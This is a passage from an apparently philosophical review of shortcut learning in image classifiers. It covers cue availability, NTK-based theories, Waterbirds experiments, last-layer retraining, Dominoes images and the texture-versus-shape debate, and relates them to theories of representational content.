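When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut cue even when it was less predictive. At an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, this bias grew with network depth.

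Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. Enlarging the circle increased the network's bias toward it. Once the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased toward it even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. This may help explain why classifiers use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

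They also tested photographs from Waterbirds. When they kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and made the background more predictive, accuracy on images whose background conflicted with the bird fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. They found a similar pattern in photographs of celebrities, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other cue.

Hermann and colleagues inferred from this that the background was more available than the bird. They then enlarged the birds, removed patches of background and turned the background grey. Each change raised accuracy on the conflicting images, as the explanation predicts. Without these results, the inference would be nearly circular, because the only evidence that the background was more available would be the reliance on it that availability is supposed to explain.

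Their results on linear models seem to contradict the two-cue example. They report that linear models are relatively unbiased and prove that linear networks have no availability bias at all, whereas the linear classifier above switches from one cue to the other when a passes 1. The experiments are easy to reconcile with the example. Their two cues were imperfect and sometimes disagreed, so one way of combining them gave the lowest loss, and a linear model can reach that combination whatever the scale of its inputs. In the example the cues never disagree, so the loss does not favour either cue, and their relative scale determines which one the classifier follows.

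The theorem uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much an update on one input changes a network's output on another. For very wide networks, this kernel stays nearly constant during training and determines its whole course. In the linear case of the theorem, the learned function has only one component. Rescaling a cue in the way the theorem considers changes that component's size but not its shape, so the measure of bias is zero by construction. The function still gives more weight to the larger cue, as in the example.

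According to the corresponding theorem, networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, favor the more available of two equally predictive cues. The proof assumes a wide two-layer network and data with little variation, and it approximates the kernel. The difference between the cues first appears in a ninth derivative, so the theorem is much better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

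### Simplicity bias

Nesting is closely related to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple functions before complicated ones. If a straight line separates the classes by one cue and only a complicated curve separates them by the other, a network tends to use the first cue. Researchers built the Dominoes images to study this tendency by pairing an easy picture with a harder one.

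Hermann and colleagues describe earlier work in which Hermann and Lampinen gave networks two equally predictive image features. After training, the networks mostly represented the feature that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. In some cases, the networks relied on a less predictive feature because its relation to the label was linear. In the nesting experiments by Hermann and colleagues, networks favoured the less deeply nested cue even though both cues had the same amplitude.

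But simplicity can't fully explain shortcuts. In the two-cue example, both cues are equally simple, and which one the network relies on depends only on the size of their signals. Nagarajan and colleagues likewise found that models relied on a spurious cue that was only partly predictive, even though the core cue was fully predictive and allowed a linear boundary.

### Two theories from 2026

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel to explain why networks learn shortcuts early and still rely on them after training. The kernel splits what a network learns into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ. Under a squared-error loss, the error along pattern i decays as e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

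In the two-cue example with 5% counterexamples, the eigenvalues are about 4.84 and 0.16. The first pattern weights the cues roughly as (1, 2.1), so it is mostly the spurious cue. A classifier trained on squared error learns this pattern about 31 times as fast as the second, which it needs to get the counterexamples right.

Lim and colleagues analyse a linear network on data that falls into clusters, most of which share the shortcut. Larger clusters give larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. They also predict that it keeps more influence after training if the examples within each cluster vary. For clusters whose centres lie at right angles, the final weight of a cluster's pattern has the size

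π‖μ‖ / (V + π‖μ‖²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ‖ is the distance of its centre from zero and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose ‖μ‖ = 1 and V = 0.5. A cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of about 0.47, and one with 5% gets about 0.09. If V = 0, both get a weight of 1, and the sizes of the clusters no longer matter.

Puli and colleagues proposed reducing shortcut learning with a loss that pushes all margins toward the same value. They proved that in their linear task a classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the core cue, provided there are more examples than input dimensions. Lim and colleagues show that a strong penalty on large outputs, one way of controlling margins, leads to the same decision boundary as squared error, and that this boundary can still favour the shortcut. The two results are compatible because the core cue in Puli's task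 has no noise, while the data in Lim's clusters vary in every direction.

To test the theory outside linear networks, Lim and colleagues examined a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on celebrity photographs. They measured how closely different labellings of the images matched the kernel's leading patterns. A labelling based on the shortcut matched them better than the true labels did. In digit images with a patch in one corner, the match improved as they enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. The patch result is the cleaner test because, for the photographs, they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions. The predictions would therefore be expected to agree with those labels, but the stronger match with the kernel is a separate finding.

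Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, study how gradient descent groups the training examples. In their model, a network contains one subnetwork for the core cue and another for the shortcut. Each example is a "player" whose strategy is the subnetwork its gradient mainly strengthens, and whose payoff is the drop in its own loss. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads through the population, although examples occasionally switch at random.

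The model predicts that the population ends up strengthening the shortcut subnetwork if every update uses the whole data set, and the core subnetwork if each update uses a small random batch. This is because a small batch may contain many examples that favour the core cue, so strengthening the core subnetwork can succeed even when that strategy is rare overall.

Li and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, where colour agreed with the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the variance in the images and digit class for 16.61%, which fits the idea that networks learn the more prominent cue first. They trained one network on the full data set at each step and another on batches of 128 examples. Both reached 100% training accuracy. Afterwards, the examples' gradients separated mainly by colour in the full-batch network and by digit class in the small-batch one.

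Test accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with small ones. This difference is weak evidence about shortcuts, because colour still predicted the label in the test images. The gradients are more informative, and Li and colleagues also report that smaller batches reduced a direct measure of shortcut bias. But their theorems assume that the two subnetworks already exist and hardly interact. The two-cue example has no such subnetworks, and full-batch training with counterexamples ends up relying on the core cue. If the cues are perfectly coextensive, batch size also doesn't affect the direction in which the weights move, because every example pushes them along (1, a).

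Whether a feature is core under their definition also depends on which inputs are included. A feature is core if it takes the same value on two inputs exactly when their labels agree. If only the training images count, location in the star images is as much a core feature as shape. The definition distinguishes the two only if it also covers images in which location and shape predict different labels.

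### What the updates can and cannot separate

Although the two cues always occur together in training, they do not explain the classifier's success equally well, contrary to Fodor's argument. With a = 2 and weights that start at zero, the spurious cue contributes 80% of the margin on every training example and the core cue 20%, so the spurious cue does four times as much to lower the loss.

This is the kind of causal difference in the learning history that Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for requires. But it doesn't single out one cue. Both weights grew because their growth lowered the loss, so in Sober's terms there was selection for both, though more for one than the other. The difference matters on a theory of content like Neander's, but on one like Millikan's the size of the signal doesn't matter, because both cues matched the label every time.

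The difference also exists only because the cues reach the classifier as separate signals. Gradient descent can favour location over shape in the star images because the two affect the pixels differently. Suppose instead that x₁ is the pattern of pixels that a coin produces on a screen, and that a worthless gold disc would produce the same pattern. Being a coin and looking like a coin then share one input and one weight, so no update can strengthen one without the other, whatever the choice of a, batch size or stopping time. There is also no conflict input to test, since a coin and a disc give the classifier the same numbers.

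Even where the signals are separate, the classifier may not have learned just one cue. With a = 2, it computes a multiple of x₁ + 2x₂, which combines the core cue and the spurious one. It follows the spurious cue on the conflict input (1, −2). With the same weights, it answers correctly from the core cue alone when we remove the spurious cue and present (1, 0). It also follows the core cue when the spurious cue still conflicts but has less than a quarter of its training strength.

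## Waterbirds: a background cue and a bird cue in one network

Large image classifiers can also combine a core cue with a spurious one. Researchers have tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset whose makers could vary the bird and the background independently.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Waterbirds are seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards. All other birds are landbirds.

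In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. The set has 4,795 images, and the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, list all four groups:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
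| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The two cues are not quite coextensive, because 240 training images pair a bird with the opposite background. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network does worst.

Some of the labels are wrong. Jo and colleagues, crediting a 2022 paper by Asgari and others, name three landbirds that the dataset labels as waterbirds: the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. A careless text search may have caused the errors, since all three names contain the letters "tern" and terns are on the list of seabirds. A network that correctly calls a meadowlark in a forest a landbird is marked wrong. Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, reached a worst-group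 accuracy of 90.6% with the original labels and 94.1% with corrected ones.

### What ordinary training does

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. The network had already learned to classify ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. After training on Waterbirds, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images its average error rate was 2.7%, but its error rate on the worst group was 40%.

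The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so the matched groups make up 95% of the weight. Even if every error fell in the matched groups, the network would still classify more than 97% of the images in them correctly. The group with 40% errors must therefore be one of the two mismatched ones. The network had classified all the mismatched training images correctly, so it probably fitted some of them using details that did not carry over to new images, as the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues did with noise.

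Other settings made the failure much worse. With a strong penalty on large weights, the network averaged 95.7% but got only 21.3% of its worst group right. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. At that point the network was close to sorting the pictures by background alone, even though its average accuracy was still high.

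### Testing the bird without the scene

These results suggest a network that has learned about water and not about birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested that idea by placing the same test birds on plain grey. (They give the same four group sizes but attach them to the wrong groups, which would make waterbirds on water the largest.)

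They trained a ResNet-50, again starting from ImageNet weights, on each of four versions of the data. In the first, the background matched the bird half the time, so it carried no information about the label. In the second, it matched the usual 95% of the time. For the third, they discarded every mismatched image, which made the two cues coextensive. The fourth showed birds only on grey backgrounds. The table gives each network's worst-group accuracy, which for the grey test images is the lower of its accuracies on the two kinds of bird.

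| Training images | Tested on birds in scenes | Tested on birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matched | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matched | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matched | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On grey backgrounds, all four networks classify the birds almost equally well. Even the network trained without exceptions is about as accurate as the one trained on backgrounds that didn't predict the kind of bird. If grey had acted as a cue of its own, for instance by resembling water, the network would have mistaken many landbirds for waterbirds, and its accuracy on the kind of bird it classified less accurately would have been low.

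The grey-trained network is a useful control because nothing in its Waterbirds training connected a label with a scene. On birds in scenes, it still did about as badly as the 95% network, 75.2% against 73.8%. If the 95% network's score were evidence that its "waterbird" output had come to mean *water*, the grey-trained network's score would be evidence of the same, even though its Waterbirds training contained no water. A cluttered scene can make a bird harder to recognise, especially for a network trained on birds against plain grey. A low worst-group score alone therefore doesn't show that the output was about the background.

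The control is imperfect because ImageNet contains photographs of birds in their usual surroundings, so pretraining may have linked ducks with water before the Waterbirds training began. The table also omits which group was worst for each network. If scenes merely distracted the grey-trained network, it should have made errors on matched and mismatched pictures alike. Sagawa and colleagues' network had a far higher error rate on at least one mismatched group, which is better evidence that the background was affecting the answer. The 38.4% in the third row is also better evidence, because it is much lower than the grey-trained network's score.

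Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird became the spurious cue. The control gave a different result in this version. A network trained on scenes without birds still reached 91.8% accuracy on its worst group when tested on scenes with birds, while a network trained on pictures in which 95% of the birds matched their backgrounds reached 77.4%. Unfamiliar birds can therefore explain little of the second network's lower accuracy. The matched training must have made it rely on the bird, even though the bird usually fills less of the picture than the background.

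### How the two contributions add up

A classifier turns an image into a score for each label, called a logit, and picks the label with the highest score. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the logits of one trained network for the full picture, for the bird on grey and for the background alone. They found that, approximately,

logit(full picture) ≈ logit(bird on grey) + logit.

Suppose the network classifies an image as "waterbird" if its score is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. With invented numbers, a gull adds 2 to the score and a forest background subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network misclassifies the gull as a landbird. If the background is plain grey, only the gull's 2 remains and the classification is correct. The two-input classifier behaved the same way, but here the inputs are photographs and the network computes the two contributions itself.

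Additivity explains the scores in the table. The networks trained on 95% and 100% matched pictures score nearly the same on grey backgrounds, so their bird contributions are probably about equally good, and the background contribution is probably larger in the 100% network. The 95% network uses the bird as well as the background, since it still gives the right answer for almost three in four pictures in the worst group, where the background favours the wrong answer.

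### Retraining the last layer

In a ResNet, all the layers except the last turn the image into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer is a linear classifier that takes these features as inputs. If the features already distinguish the birds, changing only the last layer's weights should be enough to correct the errors.

To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues first trained the whole network normally. They then discarded the last layer, kept every other weight fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of held-out pictures with equal numbers from all four groups. A penalty drove the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They trained the last layer this way on ten random selections of the balanced pictures and averaged the weights.

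Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted as before by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, since the new layer no longer used a cue that helps with most pictures in that mix. Training every layer from scratch on the balanced pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6%. There were too few balanced pictures to train a network to recognize birds, so the new last layer must have used information already in the features.

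The size of the original failure was a poor guide to how much information about birds the network's features contained. Making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger in the original training lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 24.1%, but a new last layer still raised it to 88.0%. The two networks' features supported almost the same accuracy on birds, even though their outputs suggested they had learned very different things.

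### What ImageNet contributed

It is tempting to conclude that the network learned about birds from Waterbirds in spite of the shortcut. For the most part it did not. Kirichenko and colleagues varied what the feature layers had been trained on, and they ran the same comparison on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious cue. These are the worst-group accuracies:

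| Training of the feature layers | Waterbirds, original last layer | Waterbirds, new last layer | CelebA, original last layer | CelebA, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The task only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

A new last layer on features never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7%, about four points less than the full procedure. Without ImageNet pretraining, a new last layer did little better than guessing. Most of the bird information was therefore present before training on Waterbirds, and ordinary training on Waterbirds mainly preserved it. This is not surprising, because ImageNet's categories include many species of bird.

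The CelebA results show that a network can also learn a core cue from the biased task itself. Training on that task alone supported 85.0%, more than training on ImageNet alone did. CelebA has 162,770 training images, about 34 times as many as Waterbirds, and 1,387 of them show blond men, who break the pattern.

A Waterbirds network is trained first on ImageNet and then on Waterbirds, which matters for any theory that derives content from a learning history. If one of the network's features represents birds, it probably gained that content from ImageNet, where the labels depended on the bird and the scenery was only partly predictive. An argument that the feature's content is indeterminate therefore has to consider ImageNet as well as the 4,795 Waterbirds pictures. The last layer's training, however, began with Waterbirds, where the bird and background cues nearly always went together.

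### Dominoes and the limits of decoding

The Dominoes images avoid the complication of pretraining. Each image has one picture above another. The top picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to classify. The bottom picture is a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version, and is harder to classify. The bottom picture always determines the label, so it is the core cue, and the digit at the top is the spurious cue.

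Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet from random weights on each version, with the top half matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the images. At 100%, worst-group accuracy was 0%, meaning that on at least one kind of mismatched image the network always gave the answer that went with the top half. To measure how much information the features held about the bottom half, they then trained a new last layer on balanced images, as before. At 95% and 99%, the new layer did almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

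When the spurious cue matched the label in every training image, the result depended on the pictures used for the core cue. The new layer told 7s from 9s with 99% accuracy and did well on coats and dresses, but not on cars and trucks. For cars and trucks, the core cue was much harder to learn than the spurious one, and the network didn't need it to predict the training labels.

As a baseline, they also trained a network on just the top halves, so it saw only 0s and 1s, and then gave it a new last layer trained on the complete images. This layer distinguished 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy, coats from dresses with 92.1% and cars from trucks with 61.4%. The network trained on complete, perfectly matched images had done about as well on the clothes and the vehicles, so only for the 7s and 9s had it clearly learned something extra about the bottom half.

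A classifier can tell a coat from a dress about nine times in ten using the features of a network trained only on images of the digits 0 and 1. We would not say that the network represents coats. The edges and strokes that help it distinguish digits also happen to differ between garments, and the classifier can exploit those differences. Because information can be this easy to decode, decodability alone is not enough for it to count as part of what a network represents.

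### Information and its use

One candidate is how the system uses its internal states. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a representation as an internal component whose function is to drive appropriate behaviour by encoding information about something outside the system. The paper reports an argument about language models by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who hold that a state that carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it, so that the state causes behaviour that fits its content. It also cites a 2023 paper by Harding, which turns criteria from philosophical theories of content into experimental tests. Her tests combine probes, small classifiers trained to read information off internal activity, with interventions that change the activity to see how the output responds.

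The digits-only network fails this requirement for coats and dresses. Its features carry the information, but nothing in the network ever used it to respond to clothes.

The bird information in the Waterbirds networks meets or nearly meets the requirement. The 94% on grey backgrounds came from the original last layer, so that layer was already using differences between birds to give different answers. In mismatched pictures the background often outweighed the bird, but the networks still used the bird cue, so it would be wrong to say that they "knew" about the birds but ignored them.

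The 7s and 9s are harder to judge. The features held more information about them than the baseline explains, yet on the worst group of mismatched images the answer always matched the top half. The network may still have used the bottom half, since in the two-input classifier the core cue contributed even to answers that went against it. Replacing the top half with black doesn't show whether it did because, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, an empty half looks more like a 1 than a 0 and so may itself act as a cue. A better test would keep the top half fixed, swap the bottom and check whether the logits change, even if the answer stays the same.

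Last-layer retraining is also harder to interpret on a theory like Millikan's, where a representation's content depends on what its consumer needs. The last layer is the consumer of the features, and retraining replaces it. The features' content could therefore change even though they respond to every picture exactly as before.

Take a feature that responds to water scenery. The original last layer used it to raise the score for "waterbird", which lowered the loss when the picture showed a waterbird. On a simple version of the consumer theory, the feature therefore meant *waterbird*, and it misrepresented the picture when a towhee stood in front of a lake. The new layer was trained on pictures in which water does not predict the type of bird, so training does not favor giving the feature any weight. If the weight is zero, the new layer does not use the feature, which therefore no longer means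 *waterbird* on the consumer theory, even though the feature itself has not changed. On a theory like Neander's, the feature represented water both before and after, because its responses and the training that produced them are the same.

On the consumer theory, a feature that responds to waterbirds keeps its content, because both last layers needed a waterbird to be present. But the water feature and the bird feature then had the same content in the original network, since both served the same layer under the same condition. The theory explains why a misleading background counts as an error, but it doesn't capture the difference between the two features that the grey test showed.

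The same reasoning applies to probes, because a probe is also a new consumer, with a training history that the experimenter chose. If content depends on the consumer, a successful probe shows that a feature *could* represent coats for some consumer, and permanently installing the probe may even give the feature that content. The probe's success doesn't show what the feature represented before the probe was added.

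### Where in the network the shortcut lies

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in how the last layer weights the features, not in the features themselves. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested where in a network a shortcut arises by training some layers on biased data and the rest on clean data. They divided each network into six blocks, with the final layer as the sixth. For Waterbirds, the clean data paired birds with random backgrounds. In the biased data, they replaced 127 of every 128 pictures with versions whose background matched the bird. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet misclassified 2.1% of clean test pictures after clean training and 18.2% after biased training, a difference of 16.1 points.

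They measured *core feature forgetting* by training the early blocks on biased data and the later blocks on clean data, then counting how many of the extra errors remained. Errors that remained suggest that the early blocks failed to pass on the information needed to recognise the bird. They measured *spurious feature encoding* by training the early blocks on clean data and the later blocks on biased data, then counting how many of the extra errors disappeared. The errors that disappeared had depended on early blocks that had learned to supply the background cue. In both cases they trained the mixed network alongside the ordinary one, so that the blocks could adapt to each other gradually.

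Forgetting was concentrated at the end of the network. Training only the last layer of the ResNet-18 on clean data removed about 67% of the extra errors, and training the last two blocks on clean data removed about 96%. In the three other architectures tested, training only the last layer removed 67% to 80%. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading name for the last layer's share, because the earlier blocks must still have carried the bird information for a new last layer to use. The result agrees well with the success of last-layer retraining.

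For encoding, by contrast, training only the last layer on biased data, on top of features from clean training, produced almost none of the extra errors. The last layer accounted for 0.4% of the encoding, and the other blocks shared the rest, with the largest shares in the fourth and fifth. So a last layer trained on matched pictures hardly picks up the shortcut unless the features were also trained on matched pictures. In terms of the two-input classifier, clean training may leave the background signal small, which would make *a* small and let the bird signal determine the output.

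The claim that the features are not at fault is therefore too strong. Changing the last layer removes most of the errors, but changing the features removes nearly all of them. Tsoy and Konstantinov also could not trace the shortcut to any single block. In one of their tests, on small photographs watermarked with a digit, the encoding shares of individual blocks added up to well over 100% in three of the four architectures, because the blocks depended on one another. They also found that the location of the encoding varied mainly with the data and the architecture, while the location of the forgetting varied mainly with the optimiser and how often the spurious cue matched the label. The vehicle of a *water* content in such a network may be a pattern spread over several layers, and it may differ from one network to the next.

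## Texture and shape: how the test changes the content read off

Unlike the background in a Waterbirds picture, an elephant's skin is part of the animal, and wrinkled grey skin is a good sign of an elephant in any setting. A classifier could rely on skin texture far more than people do without obviously taking a shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) rely on texture in this way, using pictures that combine the outline of one category with the surface of another.

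### A cat with an elephant's skin

They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, in 16 categories, and 48 photographs of textures. The texture for an animal was usually a patch of skin or fur, while the texture for a manufactured object, such as a bottle, was many of those objects side by side. They kept only photographs that all four networks in the main experiment classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface statistics of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting shape and texture cues.

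Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, classified the same images. The score was the share of shape answers among the answers that matched either cue:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture did not count, although many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. Of the remaining answers, 95.9% matched the shape for people, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

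Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape share of 81%. Since the architecture was the same, the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that could use only small patches of an image. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10.0% of the repainted ones. Tiny details are therefore often enough to classify an ordinary ImageNet picture. They concluded that standard training produces a "texture-based representation" and that training on repainted images produces a shape-based one.

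The experiment shows that the networks usually classified images by texture when texture and shape conflicted. Concluding from this that they represent texture also requires assuming that a network represents whichever cue determines its classification.

### Taking one cue away

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the conflict images themselves. The transferred "texture" often includes colour and pieces of outline, and it also fills the background, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does. The silhouette icons that people clicked on may also have encouraged them to answer by shape.

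Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape), and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts (local shape). They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people took part and chose their answers from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

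| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

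Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy the most in every row. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy from this disruption, but only a fifth when the filter weakened texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

Most newer networks, such as the convolutional network ConvNeXtV2, depended less on local shape, though EfficientNet did no better than the basic ResNet-50. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, came closest to people. But the two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so training explains much of the improvement.

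The pattern also changed with the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three domains. On ordinary photographs, disrupting shape hurt performance the most. On most of the medical datasets, removing colour caused a large drop, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions. Performance on aerial and satellite images was the most sensitive to weakened texture, perhaps because fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline. A test that compared only shape and texture would have missed the role of colour, which other researchers have tested against shape in maze agents.

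### How much damage is equal damage?

A larger loss of accuracy when a cue is altered shows greater reliance on that cue only if the alterations are equally severe. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information, while the texture filter, at close to the setting used in the experiment, left 52% of the texture information. These percentages come from different measures, so it is unclear how to compare them.

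Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to put both alterations on one scale. They describe each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features and compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is

1 − J(altered) / J(original).

A value of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. Blur weakened texture, and smoothly bending the picture disrupted shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks tested kept less accuracy under blur than under bending, which suggests they relied more on texture than on shape.

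This reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking, but matching the damage may not be the main reason, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with bending. In a pilot comparison before any matching, four of the five networks already did worse under blur than under bending (averages of 68.3% and 72.3%). Blur weakens contours as well as surfaces, so some of the loss attributed to texture may be a loss of shape. Jiang and colleagues accept that their result holds only for the alterations and features they used.

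The conflict score also has problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape share as one with 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which labels are permitted. When convolutional networks could give any of their labels to the conflict images, they averaged 4% shape answers and 21% texture answers. With a restricted set of labels, the averages were 20% and 30%, so the shape share calculated from them rises from 16% to 40% for the same networks and images.

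Kim and colleagues built a benchmark of cleaned-up shapes and textures, using categories that people easily recognise by one or the other. They scored each cue by how high the correct label ranked among the network's predictions. On this test, a ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. But recognising a cue in isolation differs from using it in an ordinary photograph, so the 0.49 does not establish how much a ResNet-50 normally relies on texture.

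### Which cue wins and which cue is needed

The two main tests can disagree even when their images are flawless. Suppose a network labels a picture "cat" if the cat score is above 1 and higher than every other score. A cat's shape adds 2 to the cat score, and visible cat fur adds 3. Of 100 ordinary cat photographs, all show the cat's shape, but only 40 are close enough to show its fur.

If we remove the fur texture, every photograph still scores 2, so the network gets all 100 right. If we remove the shape instead, only the 40 close-ups score above 1, and accuracy falls to 40%. By this test, the network's accuracy depends much more on shape than on texture.

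Now we paint clearly visible elephant skin onto each cat's shape. If elephant skin adds 3 to the elephant score, "elephant" beats "cat" by 3 to 2 every time. The shape share is 0%, even though the network needed shape more than texture. Texture is the stronger cue when it is visible, but it often isn't visible in ordinary photographs.

The suppression result also depends on which photographs we choose. If all 100 were close-ups, the network would get every one right with either the fur or the shape suppressed. We might conclude that it needed neither cue, though it uses both. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and a different selection might have given different percentages.

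In the invented case we know the whole rule, and both test results follow from the same weights, so their disagreement is not evidence that anything about the network is indeterminate. But we can't tell from either result whether the output means *cat*, *cat fur*, *cat shape* or some combination. The tests are relevant to that question under a theory like Neander's, but much less so under one like Millikan's.

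### Whether "texture" is the right word

Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are roughly the same throughout, so one bottle has a shape but a wall of bottles is a texture. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of an object's parts as local shape. A wrinkle in an elephant's skin is a small contour that repeats, so it could count as either. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the networks in the conflict experiment may have been following local shape. If so, the two groups may be giving different names to the same cue.

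Size is a more precise description of what the network used. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so the 3 × 3 grid cut them into pieces about 75 pixels across and the 6 × 6 grid into pieces about 37 pixels across. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with the larger pieces and 28% with the smaller ones. It must therefore have relied heavily on arrangements that survive in a 75-pixel piece but not in a 37-pixel one, unless false edges from the cuts caused the drop.

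Such an arrangement may be neither a surface nor a recognisable part. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that networks probably learn some concepts that people have and some that people lack. To tell sweaters from shoes, a network could use their shapes, or pleats and shoelaces, which people also notice. It could also use a fabric texture typical of sweaters that people ignore. This texture would reliably indicate a sweater outside the training set too, unlike an accidental background.

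Freiesleben warns that researchers tend to find human concepts because those are what they look for. One method, network dissection, compares the part of a picture that activates a unit with the region where people have marked an object. Its developers counted a unit as a detector if the overlap was above 4% of the combined area, and their best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units counted as detectors of airplanes. Freiesleben therefore holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the network's predictions.

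Even a perfect overlap wouldn't show which concept a network has learned. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) gives the example of a network that may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see an airplane. The marked region is the same either way. The list of candidate concepts may also omit the right one, so the best match on the list can still be wrong. Räz compares the airplane problem to Quine's indeterminacy, but he proposes combining several methods and testing networks on artificial images, which could show whether the network responds to tubes that aren't planes. If such tests answer the question, the problem was only underdetermination, not indeterminacy.

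### Contents without a name, and no content at all

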